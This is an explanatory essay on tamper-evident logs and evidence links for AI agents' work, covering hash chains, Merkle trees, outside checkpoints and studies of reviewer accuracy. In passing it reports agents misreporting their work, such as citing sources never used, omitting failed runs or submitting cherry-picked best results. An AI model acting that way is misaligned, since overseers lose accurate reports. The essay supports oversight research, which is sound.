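# Tamper-Evident Evidence Trails for AI Outputs, and Whether They Improve Human Oversight

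## What an evidence trail is and what a reviewer needs from it

An evidence trail is the stored record behind a piece of work by an AI system. It holds the files the system used and made, a log of how it made them, and links from the claims in the finished work to whatever supports them. The idea comes from older practices. Accountants keep audit trails, scientists keep laboratory notebooks, and database researchers have long studied how to record where data came from.

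AI agents have made the need for evidence trails more pressing. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading files, and its final output often looks like finished research. A reader can question a human analyst about a report, but Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that the people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. They also describe a benchmark in which nine agents wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. That figure depends on the judge, since a second one, tried on 30 of the papers, passed twice as many as the first, but many papers failed under either judge.

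A trail improves oversight if reviewers who have it catch more errors than reviewers who have only the finished report.

### One example and its vocabulary

Suppose a company asks an AI research agent to improve an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture a label. The agent returns a short report. Its main claim is that the new classifier correctly labels 91.2% of 5,000 held-out images (4,560 images), up from 88.7% (4,435) for the old one. Held-out images are excluded from training so that the score reflects how well the classifier works on new images. The agent also provides a folder containing the image data, the code, the run log, a results table, and a predictions file with the classifier's label for each of the 5,000 images.

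Each item in that folder is an artifact, and the folder plus a list of hashes (fingerprints of the files, explained below) is an evidence bundle. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a real bundle that contains source code, sample outputs and a log entry for every call to the model. Each entry records the model's identity and settings and a hash of each prompt, response and input. A reviewer can check the hashes and confirm that the outputs derive from the recorded inputs. The published logs omit the prompts to protect anonymous peer review, so an outsider can confirm that a given prompt matches the record but cannot read the prompts there.

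A provenance record is a structured statement of what an output was made from, by which steps and by whom. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as information about entities, activities and people that is used to judge quality, reliability or trustworthiness. In the example, a provenance record would list the predictions file as the source of the results table, along with the evaluation script that produced the table, the agent that ran the script and the time it ran.

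An evidence pointer is narrower and links one claim to the exact item, or part of an item, offered in its support. For example, the "91.2%" in the report might link to one row of the results table. A pointer is resolvable if it still leads to the item it named, unchanged. Who made the link also matters. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates links the software emits as it runs from links a person or a model infers afterwards and links the agent merely declares. It rates declared links weakest, since an agent can cite a passage it never used.

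An agent's log records what happened and in what order. It is usually written by the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant that logs each of the agent's actions as one line in a plain-text file, and the software only adds lines to that file. A line such as "ran the analysis script" gives little information about what the script did, so the software also compares the working folder before and after each command.

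A trace is the step-by-step account of the run that a reviewer sees. It may be the log itself, a selection from it, or a summary that the agent wrote, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's summary "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) notes that visibility "is not the same as auditability". Even a faithful log can be hard to audit, because people rarely audit by reading from top to bottom. They start from a claim and ask which artifact supports it, what action produced that artifact and whether anyone checked it.

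### Hashes, signatures and seals

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the predictions file produces a completely different fingerprint. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the US federal standard for such methods, describes using them to detect whether a message has changed since someone computed its fingerprint. According to NIST, the US institute that publishes the standard, it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same fingerprint.

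Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who vouches for the file, but a digital signature does. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two resulting assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. A valid signature doesn't show that the information is correct, because the agent can sign a results table that contains a mistake.

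Records protected in this way are tamper-evident, meaning that a reviewer can detect a later change, but they are not tamper-proof. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011), which discusses physical devices, notes that marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof" while engineers regard it as an aspiration. Its example of tamper evidence is the security seal, which an intruder must in theory break to open the casing, but which is often easy to defeat. Like the seal, a hash does not stop anyone from editing or deleting the log. When the hash fails to match, the reviewer learns that something changed but not what was there before.

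A seal's protection also depends on where it is kept. If the hashes sit in the same folder as the files, whoever edits the log can compute a new hash and replace the old one. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, notes that checksums stored only beside its own data reveal inconsistency but not "a coordinated replacement". The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a signed summary of the log at one moment, held by a party who does not run the log. Hash chains and Merkle trees let one short summary cover a long log. Few agent systems seem to use checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared did not report tamper-evidence or signing, which leaves a trace, in their words, "trustworthy only to the extent that the party holding it is".

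### Five questions about the bundle

A reviewer who plans to rely on the classifier bundle needs a good answer to each of these questions. The faults are hypothetical, but each could occur on its own.

1. Is the record unchanged? The harness logged 4,460 correct images for the new classifier, and someone later altered one digit to make it 4,560. The log has lost its integrity, the property that entries have not changed since they were written. A hash taken before the edit and kept elsewhere would expose it.

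2. Is the record complete and true? The agent trained the new classifier twice. The first run failed, scoring below the old classifier, and the log has no entry for it. Every line that is there is genuine and every hash matches. What the log lacks is completeness, the property that everything relevant that happened was recorded. To find the gap a reviewer needs some other source, such as an independent writer: a party outside the control of the agent, its harness and the team running it, which keeps its own record of what the agent did.

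3. Does the pointer lead to the stored item? The link beside "91.2%" opens the old classifier's predictions file, where a patient reviewer counts 4,435 correct labels. The right file is in the bundle, but nothing leads to it.

4. Does the item support the claim? The link opens the right results table and the table does contain 91.2%. The column, however, gives the share of images for which the correct label was among the classifier's three best guesses. The report claims that its single best guess was correct.

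5. Does the reviewer look, and judge correctly? Some 1,100 of the test images had leaked into the training set. Both file lists are in the bundle and a comparison would take a minute, but the reviewer opens the results table, sees the expected number and signs off. If the classifier got all 1,100 of those right, it managed 3,460 of the remaining 3,900, which is 88.7%. The improvement may be nothing more than familiarity with the test.

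Hashes and signatures can reveal an altered digit and help to show that a linked file hasn't changed. They don't detect a run that nobody logged or a column that someone misread, and they don't make a hurried reviewer more careful.

Faults of these kinds do occur in agents' work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. An automatic check that only looked for the number in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values, so a reviewer who finds "91.2" in the bundle has learned very little. The same paper cites a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection in passing or not at all. Leakage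 is harder to spot. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, says that leakage is often subtle and that detecting it requires checking the full record of when and how the system used each dataset.

### What would count as better oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or referring a decision to someone more senior. People need to understand when action is needed and have the power to act. For the classifier, oversight means noticing a possible problem, judging whether it matters, and being able to stop or correct the work. A trail can help with noticing and judging, but the authority to hold back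 a classifier has to come from the company.

Gaube and colleagues would measure success by how far oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right aim, but it is hard to observe, so most experiments use outcomes that are easier to measure. Researchers take a set of AI outputs, some sound and some with known errors, and show the trail to one group of reviewers but not to another. They can count the errors each group catches and the correct work it wrongly rejects, and record how long the reviewers take and how confident they feel. A trail might make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, and the danger is that they will over-rely on the AI, accepting outputs that are wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on human oversight of AI as mixed, with inconsistent benefits even from plausible aids such as training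 or confidence scores.

Counting caught errors alone can mislead, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how ready the reviewer is to call any output wrong. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

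d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (zero at 50%, positive above it). A lower c means a reviewer who rejects more readily. The invented figures below are for 100 reports, of which 50 are faulty.

| Reviewers | Hits (of 50 faulty) | False alarms (of 50 sound) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
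|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trail | 30 | 10 | 70 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With a trail that sharpens judgement | 38 | 5 | 83 | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| With a trail that only breeds suspicion | 40 | 20 | 70 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The suspicious reviewers catch the most errors, but they are no better at telling good work from bad than the reviewers without a trail. They catch ten more errors than those reviewers and also reject ten more pieces of sound work. Their trail would look best in a study that reported only the errors caught.

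That trade can still be worth making. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the rejection threshold that maximises expected value. The threshold depends on how common errors are and on how much is at stake with faulty and with sound reports. If one report in ten is faulty and the stakes are equal, a reviewer should reject only when the evidence is at least nine times as probable for a faulty report as for a sound one. If the stakes in catching an error are nine times as large, the evidence need only be as probable for a faulty report as for a sound one. The paper also covers a correction for small tests, which often produce hit rates of exactly 0 or 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers add half a case to each count and one to each total.

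In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI's recommendation and some without. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence before answering that the theme was there. An accuracy score alone would have missed this shift. Time also differed, from 28.9 seconds a puzzle for people given only a recommendation to 48.5 for those who explored the evidence without one. Word puzzles are very different from auditing an agent's research, and a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, not an error.

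People who want better records of AI work disagree about what would make the records useful. Some emphasize sealing records against later change, and others emphasize linking each claim to the stored item that supports it. A third group wants a record that the AI system does not write. Sceptics suspect that records mostly reassure reviewers without helping them.

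## The case for sealing records against later change

Reviewers often open a record weeks or months after the work it describes, and by then someone may have a reason to change it. Suppose whoever changed 4,460 correct images to 4,560 in the classifier log also changed a hundred labels in the predictions file to match. A careful reviewer would follow the link, recount the labels and confirm the false figure. People who prioritize sealing therefore argue that review is worthless if someone can rewrite the record without being detected, because reviewers check everything against that record.

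The argument for sealing records is older than AI agents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages with none left blank and may be regularly stamped or signed by a notary or manager. If a rival later disputes who had an idea first, the inventor can say that tampering would have left marks on the paper and that an outsider saw the pages at the time. Editing a digital file needn't leave any trace on the disk, so the protection has to come from the data itself and from the outsider.

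Haber and Stornetta also gave a reason to seal everything routinely. A company produces many documents a day and learns only later which few are incriminating. If it timestamps them all when it creates them, by the time anyone knows which ones to alter, it is too late to do so undetected. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Agent logs fit this description, since a team that runs hundreds of training jobs can't know which one a customer will ask about next year.

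### Hash chains

The simplest seal is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

c₁ = H(entry 1),  c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ entry 2),  c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ entry 3), and so on,

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The last hash depends on every entry in the log and on their order. Suppose the classifier log has eight entries and the sixth holds the test result. If someone edits that entry, c₆ comes out differently, and so do c₇ and c₈. A reviewer who recomputes the chain finds that the stored hashes stop matching at entry 6. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them has the same effect.

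A chain stored only beside its own log is as easy to replace as a single hash stored there. An editor can recalculate c₆, c₇ and c₈ in a fraction of a second, and the new chain passes every internal check. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging tool for agents, describes the method as "Delete the embarrassing Tuesday, re-seal the chain". Only someone who had kept the old c₈ could detect the change. A chain is useful against a dishonest editor if the editor lacks something needed to recalculate it, or if someone else already holds its latest hash.

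### Keys that the machine erases

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) considered an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. They wanted to stop the intruder from reading entries made before the break-in and to make any change or deletion detectable. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method.

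1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain, then uses the current key to compute a short tag on the newest chain hash. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one (A₁ = H(A₀), A₂ = H(A₁), and so on) and erases the old key for good.
4. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can later recompute every key and check every tag.

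An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Forging entry 300 would require an earlier key, which the intruder could recover only by reversing the hash function, and that is infeasible. The intruder can still cut the log off at entry 300, but cannot write a valid closing entry there because the logging machine has already erased the key for that position. The trusted machine detects the missing closing entry at its next contact.

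Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants, and that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. They recall that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the log. If a fast, reliable connection were always open, the logging machine could avoid the problem by sending each entry to the trusted machine. Their scheme is for cases where the two machines communicate only occasionally.

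A further limit, which matters more for AI agents, is that anyone who holds A₀ can compute all the later keys and forge any entry. If the company that runs the agent also runs the trusted machine, the scheme protects the company from intruders, including an agent that breaks into the log server halfway through a run, but it does not protect customers from the company.

### Timestamps from an outside service

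A customer who distrusts the company needs evidence from a source outside the company. In Haber and Stornetta's basic scheme, a document's author sends its hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The document stays private, and the service doesn't have to store anything. But a dishonest service could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

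Their remedy was to link the certificates. Each one contains its own serial number, the time, the client's identity and the client's hash, along with details of the previous certificate. The service also tells each client whose request came next. Suppose that in June the classifier team wants a certificate dated March. It would have to fit between two certificates that other clients have held since March, and the second already contains details of the first. To insert the new one, a forger would have to either find two inputs with the same hash or fabricate a run of certificates long enough to exhaust a challenger who asks one client after another to show theirs.

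They also proposed a version without a central service. The document's hash determines, effectively at random, which other users must sign and date it. If one user in ten is willing to cheat and the scheme requires ten signatures, a forger can expect to try ten billion variants of the document before finding one whose ten signers are all willing to cheat.

A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. This rules out back-dating, but the document could be much older. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show a document existed before a given moment, one must "cause an event based on the document, which can be observed by others". To show that it was created after a given moment, one must include in it something nobody could have predicted before then. An agent's log could do this by including a hash that an outside service published that morning.

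### Merkle trees and short proofs

Hash chains become unwieldy in long logs because, to show that the latest hash covers an entry, the operator has to supply the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

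They used a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and continues until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. For eight entries the tree looks like this, with h6 as the hash of entry 6, and h5–6 as the hash of h5 and h6 joined together:

```
                      root
               /                \
           h1–4                  h5–8
          /    \                /    \
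      h1–2      h3–4        h5–6      h7–8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
     h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Suppose a reviewer has the root from a trustworthy source and wants to know whether entry 6, with its 4,460 correct images, is really in the log. The operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h5, h7–8 and h1–4. The reviewer then computes

h6 = H(entry 6)
h5–6 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
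h5–8 = H(h5–6 ‖ h7–8)
root = H(h1–4 ‖ h5–8)

and compares the result with the root. This is an inclusion proof. If the entry contained 4,560 instead, h6 would be different and so would everything above it. To make the proof work anyway, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The reviewer sees only hashes, not the other entries, so a company can prove that an entry is in the log without revealing the rest.

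### Checkpoints in other people's hands

An inclusion proof is only as trustworthy as the root it is checked against, and the operator computes that root. Crosby and Wallach treat the operator, who writes and signs the log, as "totally untrusted" from the start. Such an operator could publish one root on Monday and another on Friday, each with valid inclusion proofs, even though the Friday log contained a different history of Monday.

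A consistency proof rules this out. Suppose an auditor kept a checkpoint when the log had six entries and receives a new one when it has eight. (Designs differ in how they handle a half-full tree. Here the six-entry root is simply the hash of h1–4 and h5–6 joined together.) The operator sends three hashes, h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8, and the auditor makes two checks:

old root = H(h1–4 ‖ h5–6)
new root = H(h1–4 ‖ H(h5–6 ‖ h7–8))

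If both equations hold, the longer log begins with the same six entries as the shorter one. The auditor can confirm this without reading any of those entries, and can then throw the old checkpoint away. If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, h1–4 would have changed, and the operator could not feasibly find a set of hashes that satisfied both equations.

The operator's one remaining way to cheat is to keep two logs. For example, a customer sees a log that includes a failed training run, while an investor sees one without it. Each log grows consistently from one checkpoint to the next, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. They have to compare checkpoints, either by sharing them with each other or by insisting that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach have clients send each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that a client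 who later colludes with the operator can't take it back. They assume at least one incorruptible auditor and warn, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected."

Certificate Transparency is the working precedent. A website shows a browser a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that site. If the authority makes a mistake or is broken into, it might issue a certificate for the site to an impostor, and the site's owner would have no way of knowing. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, points out that it uses the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach described. Outsiders watch the logs and ask for consistency proofs, and site owners can search for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue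 a bad certificate, but the logs make it hard to keep secret.

The precedent applies only partly to AI agents. Agent logs are mostly confidential, whereas certificates are public, so far fewer people can check agent logs for problems. Major browsers also reject certificates that lack signed promises of inclusion from the certificate logs, so authorities need those logs for their certificates to work, but an agent's command usually takes effect even if nobody logged it.

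### Applying this to agents

Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, would apply these methods to agent logs. Both are Internet-Drafts, works in progress that expire after six months and carry no official endorsement.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft from August, proposes a common log format. Each record identifies the agent, the type of action, the outcome and the time, and includes the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. The last record of a session holds a session hash computed from all the record hashes. For high-risk systems, an action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database or a bank balance, needs a record both before and after it happens. The first record is meant to show that a permission check came before the action, which a log written afterwards can't do.

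The draft requires the chain but makes nearly everything else optional. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional fields, and the draft only recommends keeping the session hash in a separate append-only system. A log could therefore follow the format and still be a bare chain that its owner can quickly re-seal. A customer who receives such a log should ask who else holds the session hash.

Sharif also has to deal with privacy law, which can require a company to delete personal data from a log that is supposed to be permanent. The deleted record is replaced with a tombstone, which keeps the original's hash so that the chain still connects. This seems reasonable, but the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's wording, because the next record's hash covers the original record and not its replacement. A reader can see that a record was deleted but can't use the chain to verify the stated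 reason.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an April draft due to expire in October, requires an outside custodian for records of an AI agent's actions. SCITT is an IETF design for registering signed statements with an independent log, called a transparency service. The company that operates the agent signs a record of each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data, and submits it to a custodian that has no stake in the agent's behaviour. The custodian checks that the record continues the chain and has the next sequence number, and that the company captured it within the previous five minutes, then returns a signed receipt. An auditor can verify the record years later without the company's help.

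The scheme depends on the custodian's independence. Emirdag states that the guarantees are void if one organisation is both company and custodian, and that a company and custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress records undetected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. The usual defence is for several outsiders to compare checkpoints. The April version also uses a hash chain where Crosby and Wallach would use a tree, so an auditor connecting two distant receipts must work through every record between them.

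Both drafts store hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the data itself. A reviewer can confirm that a file is the one the agent used only if somebody kept the file.

Some of this already exists as software. Halo-record, the tool in the article by Zorz, writes a chained log from inside the agent and relies on a witness outside the operator's control to periodically store the record count and the latest hash. The tool's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by running such a witness as a service, and told Zorz that vendors volunteer for it "because it closes deals". Kuan said the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

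### Agent Flight Recorder

The most detailed test is in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). Its recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent had consulted, the code versions in use, and any other agent that had requested the action. The event leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly for privacy and contractual reasons.

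The recorder chains the events and gathers every hundred of them into a Merkle tree. It then chains the trees too. If M is the Merkle root of batch t, the value that leaves the building is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

so a missing batch breaks the sequence. The recorder sends each R, only 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that no single party can easily rewrite. The blockchain plays the part of the outsider who holds the checkpoints.

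The overhead is small. The full system used 512 bytes of storage per event and took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for plain logging. Preparing the blockchain transaction took roughly 30 milliseconds, but only once per batch. For 100,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated fees of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves a 100-second gap in which an intruder could alter events that the recorder hasn't yet anchored. Smaller batches shorten the gap but raise the fees.

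Detection was tested by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A fork is a second version of the log that branches off from the first.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

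There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the final event, because no later event held its hash. The 90% and 100% figures for the chain seem to describe an attacker who changes an event but leaves the later hashes alone. An attacker who recalculated the rest of the chain would leave no inconsistency within it. The fork test comes closest to that attack, and there the chain and the Merkle batches caught nothing until a checkpoint existed elsewhere. The last row matters most to a reviewer who doubts the operator.

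The same experiments included searches that an investigator might run. For one particular policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search on the recorder's labelled fields returned only the right one. This large gain comes from organising the log well and would be the same without sealing. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they used mostly synthetic logs, with five real coding-agent runs to check the overhead. The results show that sealing an agent's log adds little overhead and that the seals work as designed. No human reviewers took part, so the results don't show whether reviewers would catch more errors.

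Bindschaedler and colleagues consider anchoring records on a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For audits inside one company, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient. For two firms that already agree on an auditor, they think a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. They didn't test their system against these alternatives.

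This also suggests that whether review is worthless without sealing depends on who is reviewing. A team looking for honest mistakes in its own agent's work can learn a great deal from an ordinary log, since nobody has a motive to forge it. The case for sealing is much stronger when the reviewer is a customer, a regulator or an opponent in court. How often operators rewrite their logs is unclear, and none of these papers measures it.

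### When the cryptography ages

Seals can fail with time even if nobody touches the log. Emirdag provides for records that companies keep for seven years, and a method that is safe when a company seals a record may not be safe when someone checks it. Haber and Stornetta saw that this problem is worse for records than for many other uses of cryptography. If a payment system's hash function breaks, its past payments remain valid, but a break in a timestamping system's hash function calls into question every timestamp it ever issued.

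The problem became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and named no algorithms, so readers can't tell whether the findings concern SHA-256 or ECDSA, the signature method in both IETF drafts. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

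The effect of a cryptographic break on a sealed log depends on which part fails. If a signature method fails, a forger can produce a checkpoint that appears to have been validly signed years ago. But old checkpoints that outsiders already hold would still be good evidence. As Haber and Stornetta remarked, their linked certificates constrain time without relying on signatures. This is another reason to distribute copies of checkpoints widely.

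A broken hash function does more damage. If people can construct two files with the same hash, a dishonest author can prepare both, seal one and later produce the other. If they can also find a match for a file that already exists, anyone could replace sealed evidence. The forger would still need a replacement that makes sense, and a matching log entry in a strict format is harder to find than a matching string of arbitrary bits.

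The remedy in the 1991 paper is to renew timestamps before the old method breaks. Suppose the company sealed the classifier log in 2026 with an ECDSA signature. In 2027 the company gets a new timestamp, with a post-quantum signature, that covers both the old checkpoint and the old signature. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2029, the new timestamp still shows that the old signature existed in 2027, before anyone could have forged it. Renewal takes very little work because one new timestamp covers every entry under the root.

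Replacing a hash function takes more work. The company has to hash the stored files again with the new function, then get a new timestamp that covers both the new hashes and the old proofs. Otherwise, a forger could later swap in a different file that matches the old hash. The company can rehash the files only if it kept them, rather than just their hashes.

Companies also have to renew their timestamps before the method behind them is broken, and outsiders may not know when that happened. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as the methods. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether someone had broken a method before a company renewed its timestamps, and the best answer is to have renewed early.

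Log formats need a way to change algorithms without starting again. In Emirdag's draft, a special record marks the change, the custodian keeps the old public keys, and auditors check each record with the method in force when the company signed it. The draft leaves post-quantum signatures to a later version. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported on a US government call for a faster switch three days before the joint statement. Otto concluded that the ability to change algorithms is now a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

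### What sealing can and cannot reveal

The table assumes that outsiders hold checkpoints, that someone compares the log with them, and that the cryptography still holds.

| Problem | Does sealing reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry after a checkpoint | Yes | The entry no longer leads to the root that outsiders hold |
| Someone deletes or reorders entries after a checkpoint | Yes | The operator can't produce a valid consistency proof |
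| Someone back-dates an entry | Yes, with outside timestamps | Other parties already hold the certificates from that time |
| The operator shows different logs to different people | Only if they compare checkpoints | Each log is consistent by itself |
| Someone changes an entry before the first checkpoint that covers it | No | Outsiders hold nothing to compare it with |
| Someone loses or destroys a stored file | The loss, but not the contents | A hash can't restore the data |
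| The writer seals a false entry at the moment of writing | No | The hash covers whatever the writer entered |
| The agent does something that nobody logs | No | There is no entry to check |
| A claim misreads a genuine entry | No | The entry is unchanged |

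## The case for linking each claim to stored evidence

A sealed log of the classifier project might hold thousands of entries, with only a handful that bear on the claim that the new classifier labels 91.2% of the images correctly. A reviewer who has to search for them may reasonably give up. Advocates of linking claims to evidence see this search as the main obstacle to oversight. They think reviewers miss errors largely because checking takes too long, so a trail is worth having if it makes checking quick.

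### What a check costs and what it is worth

The argument starts from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which examines why experiments on AI explanations had mixed results. In these experiments, an AI recommends an answer and explains it, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers hope the two together will do better than either alone, but explanations often just make people trust the AI more, even when it is wrong. The paper argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

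Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. Highlighted words in a film review are much less useful. They show which phrases led the AI to call the review positive, but the highlighted praise may come before a damning conclusion, so the person still has to read the whole review. For other questions, a highlighted sentence can be enough, as when a line from a trusted source gives Einstein's birthplace.

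Fok and Weld tabulated 29 study-task combinations. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The team did not do so in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

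For a single decision, they add, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. This is where a link to evidence differs from a log. If the agent wrote "91.2%" from memory and found the matching row of the results table afterwards, a log that reported the opposite order would be wrong, but the row would be just as useful to someone checking the number.

A reviewer's time has a price, so a simple rule captures the argument. A check is worth making when

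cost of the check < chance of an error × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided.

Suppose one claim in twenty is wrong, a check reveals four errors in five, and catching an error saves the company $500. Checking a claim then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20. If the checker's time costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute check is worth doing because it costs $15, but an hour's search through the log costs $60, which is more than it saves.

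With these figures, checking a claim is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 minutes. A tool that cuts the search from an hour to 25 minutes saves time for people who would have checked anyway, but it gives nobody else enough reason to check. Cutting it to 15 minutes makes every similar claim worth checking. In a report with 30 such claims, the reviewer would spend $450 and could expect to avoid $600 in losses. If an error would cost $5,000, even the hour-long search is worthwhile. Links therefore matter most for the many moderately important claims that nobody would otherwise check.

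The chance that a check reveals an error matters as much as the check's cost. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files misses most misattributed values. If a check reveals one in ten of these errors, the same calculation makes it worth $2.50, or two and a half minutes of the reviewer's time. A link has to lead to the right place and show enough context for the reviewer to judge the claim.

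Some claims also need more than one link. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where an AI says which exit is nearest and draws only the route to it. They expect this to help very little, because the person can't compare that route with the other two. The claim that the new classifier beats the old one likewise needs evidence about both. If the agent said this was its best run, the reviewer would need to see all the runs.

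Some checks can also confirm a claim but not refute it. If a table fails to support a claim, the claim may still be true, just as a maze may have a solution even if the drawn route hits a wall. The reviewer then has to find better evidence or redo the analysis, and the rule above leaves out that work.

### How small a claim should be

When an AI cites a forty-page paper, the reader still has to do most of the searching for the supporting passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary source citations are too coarse for scholarly work. Their system breaks both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which parts of the answer lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. Under the extraction instructions, each claim taken from the papers must make one assertion, be faithful to the text,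 make sense out of context, and be checkable against evidence.

By that standard, the main sentence of the classifier report makes at least two claims, one about the new classifier's score and one about the old classifier's. Each should have its own link. When 26 researchers tried the system, they trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much.

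### Bundles and manifests

A link should always lead to the same evidence. If a bundle identifies its files by name alone, anyone can overwrite "results.csv" with a new table, and every link to that file will open the new one. The usual remedy is to name each item by a hash of its contents. A different table then has a different name, and a reviewer can accept a copy from any source, because recomputing the hash shows whether it is the right one.

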